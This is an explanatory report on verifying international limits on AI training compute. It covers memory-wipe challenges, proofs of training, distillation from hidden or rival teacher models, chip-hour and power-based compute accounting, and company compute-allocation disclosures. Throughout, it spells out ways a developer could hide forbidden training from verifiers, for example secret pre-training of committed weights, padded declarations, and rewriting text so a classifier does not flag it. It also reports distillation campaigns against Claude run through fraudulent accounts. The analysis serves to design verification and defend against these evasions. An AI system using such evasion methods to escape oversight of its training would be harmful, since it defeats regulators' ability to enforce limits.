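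The test detects crowding on a single chip. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the challenge data was in the server's ordinary memory instead of the chip's own. When Monfared and colleagues ran a 72-billion-parameter language model on the chip, the model needed so much memory that part of the challenge data spilled into the server's memory, and the answers slowed visibly.

The test is much weaker against help from another chip. Monfared and colleagues propose identifying chips by slight differences in how they round numbers. These differences reveal only the chip's model, so another H100 could compute the response in place of the one being tested. Their threat model explicitly allows this. That may be reasonable for checking that a customer has the promised type of chip, but it means E could be as large as the challenge itself.

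Monfared and colleagues also tested hash puzzles, delay functions and large matrix multiplications. A chip passes if its average solving time is short enough to show a required minimum rate of work. Running a language model on the same chip made the puzzles take longer, so slow answers can be a sign of other work. But an undeclared chip could solve the puzzles at full speed while the declared one trained a model. They present their measurements as indicators, not cryptographic proof, and have not yet measured how often the tests would raise false alarms or miss hidden work.

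The 20 GB left over on each chip in the memory test adds up to 200 TB across a cluster of 10,000 chips. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, the gradients (the computed directions of change) and the optimizer's records, so the 100-billion-parameter model in the opening case would need about 1.6 TB, plus working space. To rule out a hidden run of that size, the challenge would have to fill almost all of the cluster's memory, which would also stop the legitimate work.

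A memory wipe involves such an interruption. In *Memory Wipes*, a post from the engineering company Amodo Design, samdorey applies secure erasure to AI servers. The Verifier sends a short seed, and the server uses it to compute a long table of hashes that overwrites its memory. Each entry depends on earlier ones. The Verifier then asks for random entries and allows very little time for each answer.

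If the developer secretly kept 1% of the memory for other data, the chance that 1,000 random questions would all miss that 1% is about 4 × 10^-5. The developer might try to recompute a missing entry when the Verifier asks for it. In samdorey's tests, the server's processor could compute about 40,900 hashes in a millisecond, the assumed time for a question and answer to travel. The table for the server's main memory was therefore built so that recomputing any of the tested entries takes at least 65,536 hashes.

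After a successful wipe, a hidden run could not continue from weights stored on the server. The model in the opening case takes up 200 GB at two bytes per weight, while samdorey expects to reduce the memory that cannot be overwritten to less than about 1 GB. Extrapolating from tests on H200 chips, the post estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. Wiping the tray's disks as well could bring this to more than 24 hours, because disks are slow to write to.

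The wipe must also cover every connected device at once, or the developer could move its data from one to another. A time limit of one millisecond would not prevent this, because data-centre switches add only microseconds of delay and a neighbouring machine could supply the answer in time. The Verifier would have to set a shorter limit or physically disconnect the machines. Even then, the wipe shows only that these machines held no hidden data at that moment, and the second cluster in world B never receives a challenge.

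Other ways to prove a negative claim also start from a known set of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) names two ways an operator can show that chips are not taking part in a large training run. The operator can show that the chips are incapable of it, for example because they sit in small groups whose connections are too slow for joint training, or that enough of their chip-hours went to other work.

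Special hardware could strengthen such claims. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors it. They write that states could then prove that no model above a compute threshold had ever been trained on "a particular set of flexHEG devices", their name for these sealed units. The claim would depend on the seals resisting tampering by a state, and it would not cover ordinary chips elsewhere.

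### The four checks behind a negative claim

Baker and colleagues set out what a Verifier would have to establish to rule out forbidden large-scale AI work altogether. They adapted their framework from one used by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear facilities. Organisations first declare which large clusters they own and what they use them for. The Verifier then has four things to check:

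1. The declarations are accurate. This check fails if the developer declares a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP that really used 1.2 × 10^25.
2. The declared work is permitted. This check fails if the developer openly declares a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and nobody notices that it is over the limit.
3. The known chips did nothing else. This check fails if the developer uses the declared cluster for a secret run after the declared 19 days are over.
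4. There are no unknown chips. This check fails in world B, where the developer has a second cluster abroad.

If all four conditions hold, no forbidden large-scale work took place. Baker and colleagues define large-scale as thousands of high-end chips working for several months, so smaller violations could still go undetected.

Proofs of training serve the part of the first check that concerns training. Data centres also run finished models and do work unrelated to AI, and the Verifier needs other evidence for those declarations. Proofs of training also help with part of the second check. They can show that a run stayed below a ceiling or used only approved data, because these are properties of the transcript. A rule about what the model can do would require tests of the model itself. The third and fourth checks require evidence about the chips.

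A Verifier needs only the first check to confirm that a particular run took place as described, but it needs all four to confirm that a developer did nothing above the limit. The weakest check then roughly determines the chance of catching a violation. Suppose the four checks would detect a violation with probabilities of 99%, 95%, 80% and 10%. A developer that wanted to cheat would use a hidden cluster and face a 10% chance of being caught. Improving the first check from 99% to 99.9999% would not change that chance.

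Baker and colleagues point out an exception to this rule. A developer could spread a violation over several checks, for example by doing half of a forbidden run on declared chips and half on hidden ones, so that each half looks too small to matter. They suggest leaving a margin, such as setting each check's threshold at half the overall limit.

Research on the third and fourth checks has largely been separate. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording hashes of all data that enters or leaves a known cluster, to make it infeasible to smuggle out the results of undeclared work through the monitored cables. Another version of the proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), places undeclared computing resources "fully outside" its scope. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*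 (2026) instead looks for undeclared chips through their electricity use, and assumes that inspectors are already checking the declared data centres.

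## Computation behind a model that its proof does not show

Much of the computation behind a model can happen outside the training run that its proof covers, and often the developer isn't trying to hide it. Large runs follow months of trial runs, and many models train on text generated by other models. The compute count in the final run's proof excludes this work.

### Experiments and abandoned runs

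Before a large run, developers train many smaller models to choose the learning rate, the mix of data and the shape of the model. The developer in the opening case might run 200 trials, each with 1% of the compute of the final run. Together they would use 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, twice as much as the final run, and bring the total to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. None of these trials appear in the transcript, because the developer commits to its settings only after they are finished, and no one can tell from a setting such as the learning rate how many trials were run to choose it.

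The developer could also train five full-size models and release only the best one, with a proof that does not cover the other four. If training becomes unstable, engineers can return to an earlier checkpoint and continue with different data, so the transcript of the released model contains only the successful branch. The abandoned steps are easier to notice than separate trials, because the network taps in the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would reveal them. The taps would not reveal trials that ran on another cluster or finished before the auditor installed the taps.

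A large laboratory can use more computing for experiments than for final training runs. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that most of it did not go to the final training runs of released models. This is an outside estimate, and it is in dollars rather than FLOP.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies publish a breakdown of their compute use, perhaps every two weeks. To show the format, they give made-up figures for a company that uses 64% of its compute for research and development that makes models more capable and 19% for serving customers, while 7% sits idle. The 64% includes experiments, data generation and training, so a proof of the final training run would cover only part of it.

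It is debatable whether a compute limit should count experiments. A trial with 1% of the compute produces a model too weak to be of much concern, but compute used in trials can replace compute in the final run. If the 200 trials uncover settings that halve the compute needed for a given level of ability, the declared run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that previously took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer would have stayed under the limit by moving work out of the run, and it could use the same settings for its next model.

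### Starting weights that are already trained

A commitment to the starting weights fixes their values but doesn't show where they came from. A new model's random weights and a trained model's weights fill tables of the same shape, and their hashes have the same length and look equally random.

Suppose a developer wants to train a 100-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and exceeds the limit of 10^25. It trains the model on the first 10 trillion tokens in secret. It then commits to the resulting weights as the start of a declared run and trains on the other 10 trillion. The counter records only the declared half and ends at 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Every declared step is genuine, and the auditor's test step at the beginning also passes, because that step starts from whatever weights the developer committed to.

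An auditor could try to catch this by measuring how well the starting weights predict text. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens assigns each one roughly equal probability, so its average loss is close to ln(128,000), or about 11.8. A well-trained model might have a loss of around 2. The developer could defeat this test by replacing the last layer of a trained model with random numbers. The model would then predict as badly as an untrained one, but its other layers would keep what they had learned, and a little more training could restore its performance.

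A better test requires the developer to generate the starting weights from a short seed with a public program. A 256-bit seed cannot contain a trained 200 GB model, so if the program turns the seed into the committed weights, the weights are new. Choi and colleagues' scheme, which derives the seed from the dataset, relies on the same principle.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe proving where the starting weights came from as unfinished work, separate from their 13 numbered open problems. Such a proof still needs public records of how the developer initialized the model, exact definitions of the initialization programs, a standard order for storing the weights, and rules for rounding them. It also needs an exact method for drawing numbers from a bell curve, which many programs use to choose starting weights. Two software libraries can calculate the curve slightly differently, and a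 one-bit difference would change the hash. These look like standardization problems and seem much easier than proving the backward pass.

Requiring every run to start from new weights would prevent the split run above, but it would also forbid ordinary fine-tuning, which starts from a trained model. For fine-tuning runs, the Verifier would also need a proof of the earlier training.

### A small student and a large hidden teacher

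Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading laboratories routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions for customers. The student never receives the teacher's weights, so a check on the student's starting weights would not reveal the teacher.

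Take a student with 8 billion parameters that trains on 2 trillion tokens, all written by a teacher with 400 billion parameters. The teacher itself trained on 15 trillion tokens. Generating text needs only the forward pass, so it takes 2ND instead of 6ND. The three parts of the computation are:

- Training the student: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP
- Training the teacher: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP
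- Generating the data: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the limit in the opening case. A proof of the student's run would be valid but would show only 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 0.25% of the total.

The true total could be even higher. If the teacher wrote five drafts of every passage and the developer kept the best, generating the data would take 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The student would still train on 2 trillion tokens, so its proof would show the same figure.

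Reading the dataset would not settle whether a model wrote it, since text carries no reliable mark of its author. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design would let a developer prove that a public classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, flags less than a certain share of the committed data. A regulator could choose a classifier designed to detect machine-written text. Checking about 73,000 random passages would estimate the flagged share to within one percentage point, with a one in a million chance of a larger error. But the result would be only as reliable as the classifier, and because the classifier is public, a developer could run it beforehand and rewrite whatever it flagged.

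A separate problem is how much of the teacher's compute to count toward each student. If ten students learn from one teacher and each student's total includes the full 3.6 × 10^25, the same compute is counted ten times. Dividing it equally adds only 3.6 × 10^24 to each total, but would let a developer lower the figure for one model by training more of them. The choice matters a lot where duties depend on each model's total, but little under a ban like the one in the opening case, because the teacher's own run breaks that ban.

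The student's own 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP is a poor measure of its ability because it leaves out most of the computation the student benefits from. Using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP instead would imply that the student is as strong as its teacher, but a student 50 times smaller will usually be weaker.

### Distillation from a competitor's model

The teacher may also belong to another company. OpenAI said in January 2025 it had seen signs that DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, had distilled OpenAI's models. According to Just Security, OpenAI later told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected model outputs.

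In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. VentureBeat reported that MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of them, and that Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

Accusations of distillation grew that autumn. A US government advisory of 8 September named six Chinese companies (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026), and Anthropic attributed campaigns to seven laboratories. Anthropic linked one campaign, of 151 million exchanges, to Alibaba (ClawBeat, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026, summarizing a report in The Hacker News). At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot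 of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

Most of these accounts come from companies that compete with the laboratories they accuse. They also give counts of exchanges, which are little indication of how much distillation contributed to the resulting models. EconoTimes points out that the disclosures do not measure distillation's overall role in China's AI sector.

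The exchanges themselves probably took little compute. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models. If an exchange contains 2,000 tokens and the model uses 400 billion parameters for each token, 16 million exchanges would take about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and 151 million about 2.4 × 10^23, or 2.4% of a limit of 10^25. The exchanges ran on chips that serve Anthropic's customers. Even a perfect record of every chip the student's developer owned would omit that computation and the teacher's training.

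A developer can train a student model on a teacher's outputs without an account with the teacher's owner. Some of the campaigns ClawBeat lists used users' transcripts bought from resellers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers direct attacks fairly simple to stop but calls purchased conversations an elusive route. The student's developer might then buy a dataset in good faith without knowing which model generated it.

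### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a fixed rule, such as whether code passes its tests, or from a reward model, a second network trained to grade answers. Many methods also compare the model with a frozen earlier copy, called the reference model, to keep it from changing too much.

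The weight updates may be only a modest part of this work. Suppose all the models have N parameters. For each token, writing the attempt, grading it and running the reference model take about 2N FLOP each, and updating the weights takes about 6N, which is half of the 12N total. If the developer grades four attempts for every one it trains on, writing and grading take 16N per token used, so the total rises to 24N and the updates are only a quarter of it. A proof that treated the chosen attempts as an ordinary dataset would leave out the other three quarters, as well as the training of the reward model.

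Training after pre-training can greatly affect a model's ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet) had almost the same prediction error after pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower error than the company's o3, a model trained to reason, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The test settings varied, so small gaps may mean little. Still, a proof that covered only pre-training would miss computation that clearly affects what the finished model can do.

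Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues outline how a later version of their design could cover reinforcement learning. The developer would commit to the random seeds used to generate the model's attempts. The seeds and the committed model fully determine the attempts, so a proof could show that the model produced the stored ones. The private specification would include a fixed scoring rule. They recommend starting with fixed rules for mathematics and code, because the developer then wouldn't have to prove how it trained a reward model.

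### Outside estimates of training compute

Without proofs, outsiders estimate a model's compute from clues such as its price, its speed and the chips its developer can use. These estimates can be far off. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote on 4 December that public estimates of Claude models' training compute have typically been too high. He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP.

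The figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong forum discussion that cites a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov said he had estimated the first training of the Claude Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute. After Anthropic's statement, he halved his estimate to about 25,000 H100s' worth.

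Nesov also guessed that a later version, Opus 4.8, might have learned partly from a larger Anthropic model, Mythos 5. If he is right, a figure for the training of Opus 4.8 alone would leave out the training of Mythos 5. The model's total training compute could then be 10^26 or more even if "less than 10^26" is accurate for its own training. Anthropic's figure is also self-reported, so a regulator would have a better-informed number than Nesov's but no independent check on it.

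### What the laws count

Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act says that cumulative compute includes compute used for activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". This clearly covers the 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP used to generate the student's data, but the recital does not mention training a teacher or failed experiments.

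Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another provider's model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A developer that uses 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore usually not take on a provider's duties for the whole model, although the original provider would still have them.

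California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier model. The total for a model built on inherited weights therefore includes the compute used to train those weights. The definition does not list compute used to generate training data, train a teacher model or run experiments.

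New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 separately covered a model distilled from a frontier model if training the student cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it to follow California's law more closely.

Even the original distillation rule would not have covered the 8-billion-parameter student, because its teacher is below 10^26 and the student costs far too little. At 50% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, the student's run would take about 54,000 H100 hours and cost roughly $110,000. Generating the data would add about $1.8 million.

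The table shows how the student's figure depends on the items that a rule counts.

| Items counted | Student's figure in FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 9.6 × 10^22 | No |
| Its training and the generated data | 1.7 × 10^24 | No |
| Its training, the generated data and the teacher's training | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |

The student stays below 10^26 FLOPs however its compute is counted. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on McCandlish's comments, says that Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53 and has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. The lower threshold would cover the teacher, but only if somebody knew the teacher existed.

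### Chaining proofs from teacher to student

If a developer declares everything that went into a model, separate proofs could cover most of it. The student in the example would need three:

1. A proof of training shows that the teacher's run took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and ended with certain committed weights.
2. A proof of inference shows that a model with those weights wrote the texts in a committed collection.
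3. A proof of training shows that the student learned from that collection, using 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

The Verifier checks that the hashes match from one proof to the next and adds up the compute. In general,

C(M) = sum of F(a) over every a in A(M)

Here A(M) is the set of declared runs and data-generation jobs behind model M, including its own training, and F(a) is the compute used by each item a in that set. Counting each item once matters when two branches share an ancestor, as when a teacher and a reward model both started from the same pre-trained weights.

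Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose links of this kind for reinforcement learning. The reward model's training run would have its own commitment, cited in the main model's specification, and the reference model would link back to the proof of its pre-training. Experiments could also have proofs if the developer declared them, but nothing in the final model would point to those experiments.

The proof of inference would take the most chip time. FlashProve's proofs take 70 to 95 times the chip time of running the model, so proving all 2 trillion tokens would take more chip time than training the teacher did. Proving a random 1% of the text would take slightly less chip time than generating all of it, and would probably reveal whether much of the text came from a different model.

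A chain of proofs can cover the full history of a model's weights. A regulator could accept starting weights only if they were newly generated from a seed or were the final weights in an earlier proof. Weights from a secret run are neither, so the developer in the split-run example could not produce a valid proof. The regulator would not have to rely on the developer's honesty about earlier runs, but would need the missing proof that starting weights are new.

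Data has no equivalent of a seed. A developer who wants to hide the teacher can omit the first two proofs and declare the 2 trillion tokens to be text from the web. The student's proof would still pass, and an honest developer whose text did come from the web could submit the same evidence, as in the two-worlds argument.

A regulator might respond by accepting only data with a documented origin, such as text signed by its publisher or archived before capable language models existed. This would make a hidden teacher model harder to use, but it would exclude much legitimate recent text. The regulator would also have to trust the signers, because a contractor could sign model-written text as human work, and the signature would show only who had vouched for it.

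The teacher's computation does leave traces on the chips that ran it. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that cloud companies could use billing records and basic technical data to work out how much compute a customer's job used and whether it was training or inference. The companies could not identify the training data without access to the customer's code and data. A cloud company might therefore see that a customer had used 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP for inference, but not that the output had gone into a student's dataset.

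Dean and Larsen's proposed logs would close this gap with a field that records whether the output of each customer-facing job is used in training. The AI company would fill in the field itself, and an outside auditor would have to check it.

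## Accounting for all the work done on known chips

An AI chip that spends an hour working flat out on one job cannot give the same hour to another. If a regulator knows how many chips a developer has, it can work out how much they could have computed, then subtract everything the developer has proved they did:

hidden work ≤ capacity of the known chips − verified declared work

Baker and colleagues call this comparison compute accounting. A developer's claim that it did no secret training on its declared chips holds if the compute left after subtracting the declared work is too small for a forbidden run. The list of chips has to be complete, which requires separate evidence, and the declared work has to be genuine.

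Proofs of training help verify the declared work. Without them, a developer could use its chips for a secret run and account for their time by declaring work that never took place. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to inflate a declaration. A developer could declare the same job twice, submit a program full of useless calculations that the chips never carried out, or claim that a large model wrote text that a method using much less compute could have predicted. They consider the useless calculations the hardest to rule out, and suggest having a compiler and an AI model search the code for them. Repeating part of the run would not expose them, because the program gives the same answer with or without them.

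Chips are easier to account for than data or algorithms, which take up almost no physical space. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, lists the amount and allocation of compute among what outsiders can verify now or soon. Allocation is harder to verify than amount. Baker and colleagues write that there is no simple way to tell how fast an AI chip is computing, even with sensors attached, because utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the job, the hardware and the software. They describe three accounting methods that handle this problem differently.

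### Counting chip-hours

One method assumes that the developer ran its declared work efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × assumed utilization)

The regulator compares the result with the number of hours the chips were active.

Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips that ran for 90 days, or 43.2 million chip-hours. Each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, so at 50% utilization it performs 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per hour. The developer declares many jobs, none of them above the limit of 10^25 FLOP, and proves that they add up to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. These jobs account for 27.8 million chip-hours, or 64% of the total. The developer could have used the other 15.4 million for a secret run of 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost three times the limit.

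A secret run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 5.6 million chip-hours at the same utilization. To rule it out, the developer must explain at least 87% of the total.

An honest developer could easily fail this test. If its chips were busy for all 90 days but reached only 40% utilization, they would have done 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP of declared work. At the assumed 50% utilization, that work accounts for only 34.6 million chip-hours, or 80% of the total.

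The regulator could lower its assumed utilization to 40%, and the same work would then account for every chip-hour. But a developer that secretly reached 50% could finish the work in 34.6 million chip-hours and use the other 8.6 million for a hidden run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Across this cluster, each percentage point of utilization equals about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. To rule out a hidden run at the limit, the regulator would have to know the developer's best achievable utilization to within about six points, or about 0.6 points with 200,000 chips. Baker and colleagues make the general point that if the forbidden amount is a small fraction of all the compute in use, it can fall within the margin of error.

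They suggest basing the assumption on what similar jobs have achieved on similar clusters, refined by theoretical models of the hardware. For training, utilization of around 50% is already common. The regulator could also help a slow developer reach the assumed figure, perhaps with compensation. That would require sharing technical know-how, which may be awkward between rival states.

The length of the accounting period also matters. A developer allowed to leave 9 × 10^24 FLOP unexplained in each 90-day period could pass four checks in a row and still complete a secret run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP over the year. The regulator therefore has to carry the unexplained balance forward, and its accounting must become more precise with each period it adds.

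A chip's peak rate also depends on the number format. An H100 performs twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so a developer that declared 16-bit training but used 8-bit numbers might need only half the chip-hours that the regulator credited to it. A proof that fixes the number format would prevent this. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that technical ambiguities in counting compute could open loopholes in laws that rely on thresholds, and leaving the number format unspecified would open one.

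### Inferring the work from measurements

Sensors offer a way to estimate the number of operations without assuming a utilization. If a meter records a chip's power use, the regulator can multiply it by the chip's energy efficiency:

total hardware operations = ∫ P(t) × E(t) dt

Here P(t) is the power in watts at time t, and E(t) is the number of operations the chip performs per joule. The integral adds up the operations over the period.

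E is hard to find because it depends on the number format, how much data moves in and out of memory, the chip's clock speed and the cooling. Even the weather can affect a cluster's performance. When Meta trained Llama 3, for example, throughput varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day.

One power reading may also fit several jobs that involve different numbers of operations. Baker and colleagues give an example with two servers. The first server's reading fits either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and the second's fits either 200 of A or 100 of B. A developer that ran the larger job on each server, 400 operations in total, could declare the smaller ones, 200 in total, and both readings would still match. To prevent this, the regulator could reject combinations of jobs that amount to much less work than the readings allow.

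Repeated operations cause a further error. In the backward pass, chips often recalculate values from the forward pass, because this can be cheaper than storing and fetching them. Model FLOP utilization counts each operation once, while hardware FLOP utilization also counts the repeats. Since a sensor detects all of them, the regulator has to scale up the declared work before comparing:

hardware operations explained = declared FLOP × (hardware utilization ÷ model utilization)

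If a developer repeats the whole forward pass, training takes 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6, so the ratio is 4/3. For declared work of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a perfect sensor would then count 6.7 × 10^25 operations. If the regulator made no allowance for repeats, it would suspect an honest developer of hiding 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Allowing the full ratio would let a dishonest developer hide the same amount by storing the values instead of recomputing them and using the saved operations for a secret run.

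Baker and colleagues propose that the rules set a maximum ratio. A ratio of 1 would remove the ambiguity but make training considerably less efficient. This method is easier to apply to inference, because running a finished model involves no backward pass and normally repeats no computation.

Their remaining method avoids converting measurements into operations:

chip-hours explained = chip-hours whose physical signature matches a verified job

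A signature is a pattern over time, for example in power use or in the data that enters and leaves a chip. The regulator can find the expected pattern by running the declared job on similar chips of its own, or by modelling it. Early experiments are encouraging. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports that the current a chip draws can reveal training hidden between declared jobs.

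A developer might still find a way to run a declared job in fewer chip-hours while preserving its signature, and use the saved time for other work. Baker and colleagues list this as an attack that needs study. They also suggest using signatures to support the chip-hour method, because a trick that raises a developer's utilization above the regulator's assumption may change the pattern of power use.

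All these methods infer what happened inside a chip from outside it. Baker and colleagues expect them to work best where a small amount of undeclared work would not matter much. As better algorithms let developers do more with less compute, smaller amounts of undeclared work will matter.

### Idle chips and work unrelated to AI

Some chip-hours have no declared computation because the chips were idle. Clusters keep spare machines ready to replace any that fail, and new racks can wait weeks before they start work. If the developer in the example reported that 7% of its chip-hours were idle, that would be about 3 million hours, enough for 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP of hidden training. The regulator could leave a chip out of the total while a meter showed that it was off. But a spare that is switched on draws power even when idle, so the regulator would need to determine whether it was computing.

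AI chips can also run climate models, simulate molecules or price financial products. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish these jobs from AI training, so a false label could hide a lot of training. Baker and colleagues would be suspicious of a major AI company that claimed to spend $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. At $2 per chip-hour and the rates in the example, that sum would buy 9 × 10^26 FLOP of training, or 90 times the limit.

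Baker and colleagues suggest that the regulator could check many simulations the way proof of learning checks training runs, by rerunning a few randomly chosen segments. Some outputs, such as those of cryptocurrency mining, are quick to check directly. If no such check exists for a job, the developer could move it to ordinary processors that are of little use for AI training.

With so many sources of error, accounts will sometimes fail to balance for innocent reasons. Baker and colleagues recommend that the regulator first ask for an explanation, then investigate the facility or project more closely. In extreme cases, it could demand that the developer switch off the cluster during the investigation. They also suggest partial penalties for unresolved shortfalls, so that a developer cannot build up a large violation from many small, ambiguous ones.

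### Disclosing how a company uses its compute

Dean and Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, want to apply compute accounting to whole companies to slow AI development. Their November 2026 proposal combines the regular compute reports described earlier with a cap. From January 2027, a company could use no more than 15% of its compute to make models more capable. They roughly estimate that this would add a year before an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly develop better successors. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

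Each company would keep a database of every job, with the chip type, the time window and the chip-hours used. The other entries depend on the job:

- Research and development jobs list their owner, code and datasets, with links to any other jobs or AI agents they started.
- Inference jobs list the account that made the request, the model and the number of tokens. The company also keeps the text, unless the customer has an agreement under which it retains no data.
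- Monitoring jobs, which check for misuse, list the model they use and the jobs they watch.

The company would convert all its chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. AI systems and human staff would then sort the jobs by whether they contribute to capabilities. A job that improves capabilities at all would count towards the cap, even if it also makes models safer. Dean and Larsen admit they cannot define this boundary precisely.

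A cap on the share of chip-hours avoids the problem of utilization, because an hour counts in full however fast the chip runs. For the same reason, the cap does not limit FLOP. A company that doubled its utilization could do twice as much training without changing its reported share.

A third-party auditor would check each report. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the audit into two tasks: confirming that the compute the auditor can see follows the claimed allocation, and confirming that the company is not using any other compute.

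The reports would give the public some material for the first task. They would include the estimation method, an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute from those the company says do not contribute to capabilities. A mislabelled project that used 10% of the compute in this category would have a 96% chance of appearing among 30 random picks, and one that used 1% would have a 26% chance. A reader would still have to recognize the false label from the description, and a job that never entered the database could not be picked.

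Lifland argues that almost any rule for slowing AI development, short of switching off the chips, depends on both tasks, because a company could break the rule on unmonitored compute. This includes rules that do not mention compute. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) discusses one such rule, which would let companies use only models several months old for AI research. To enforce it, the auditor would have to know that no job inside the company was running a newer model.

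Dean and Larsen do not think their basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, during which companies would have a strong incentive to cheat. They worry most about companies mislabeling capabilities work or using outside compute, both of which they say can happen without deliberate deception. To discourage false reports, they want the disclosures to move as soon as possible to a channel that carries real legal liability, such as financial filings.

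They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even if the company were under strong pressure to cheat. This figure is a reasoned estimate, since no company has yet run such a system. If the 6% refers to a share of the company's total compute, a company that reported 15% for capabilities work might really be using 21%. That is still far below the 64% in their illustration of a company that is not slowing down, so the disclosure would be informative.

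Whether a 6% error is small enough for a FLOP limit depends on how many chips the company has. On the 20,000 chips in the example, it amounts to 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, or about half the limit. For a company with a million such chips, it equals the work of 60,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in less than four days.

### Rules that allow only inference

If a rule forbade all training on the monitored chips, the regulator would not need to measure the size of each training run, because any training would be a violation. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) defines inference-only verification as showing that monitored compute only runs permitted models. The regulator could repeat a sample of the work or require zero-knowledge proofs, but would still need a way to account for undeclared computation. AI 2040, a policy plan that also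 appears in the AI Futures Project's proposals, recommends starting with inference-only verification and adding verified training later.

The technology is closer to ready than proofs of training. FlashProve can already tie a reply to a committed set of weights, so a regulator could keep a list of permitted models and check a random sample of replies against it. Baker and colleagues find that developers can make inference exactly repeatable with fairly simple methods. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo, the engineering company behind the memory-wipe tests, lists claims it hopes to make provable, including that certain compute is doing only inference.

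*Notes on software based compute usage verification* asks whether a chip's owner could prove cryptographically that the chip is "not doing very much besides a particular allowed computation". Such a proof might make a pause in AI development politically easier. Like the memory challenges described earlier, it would have to rely on a known physical limit of the chip.

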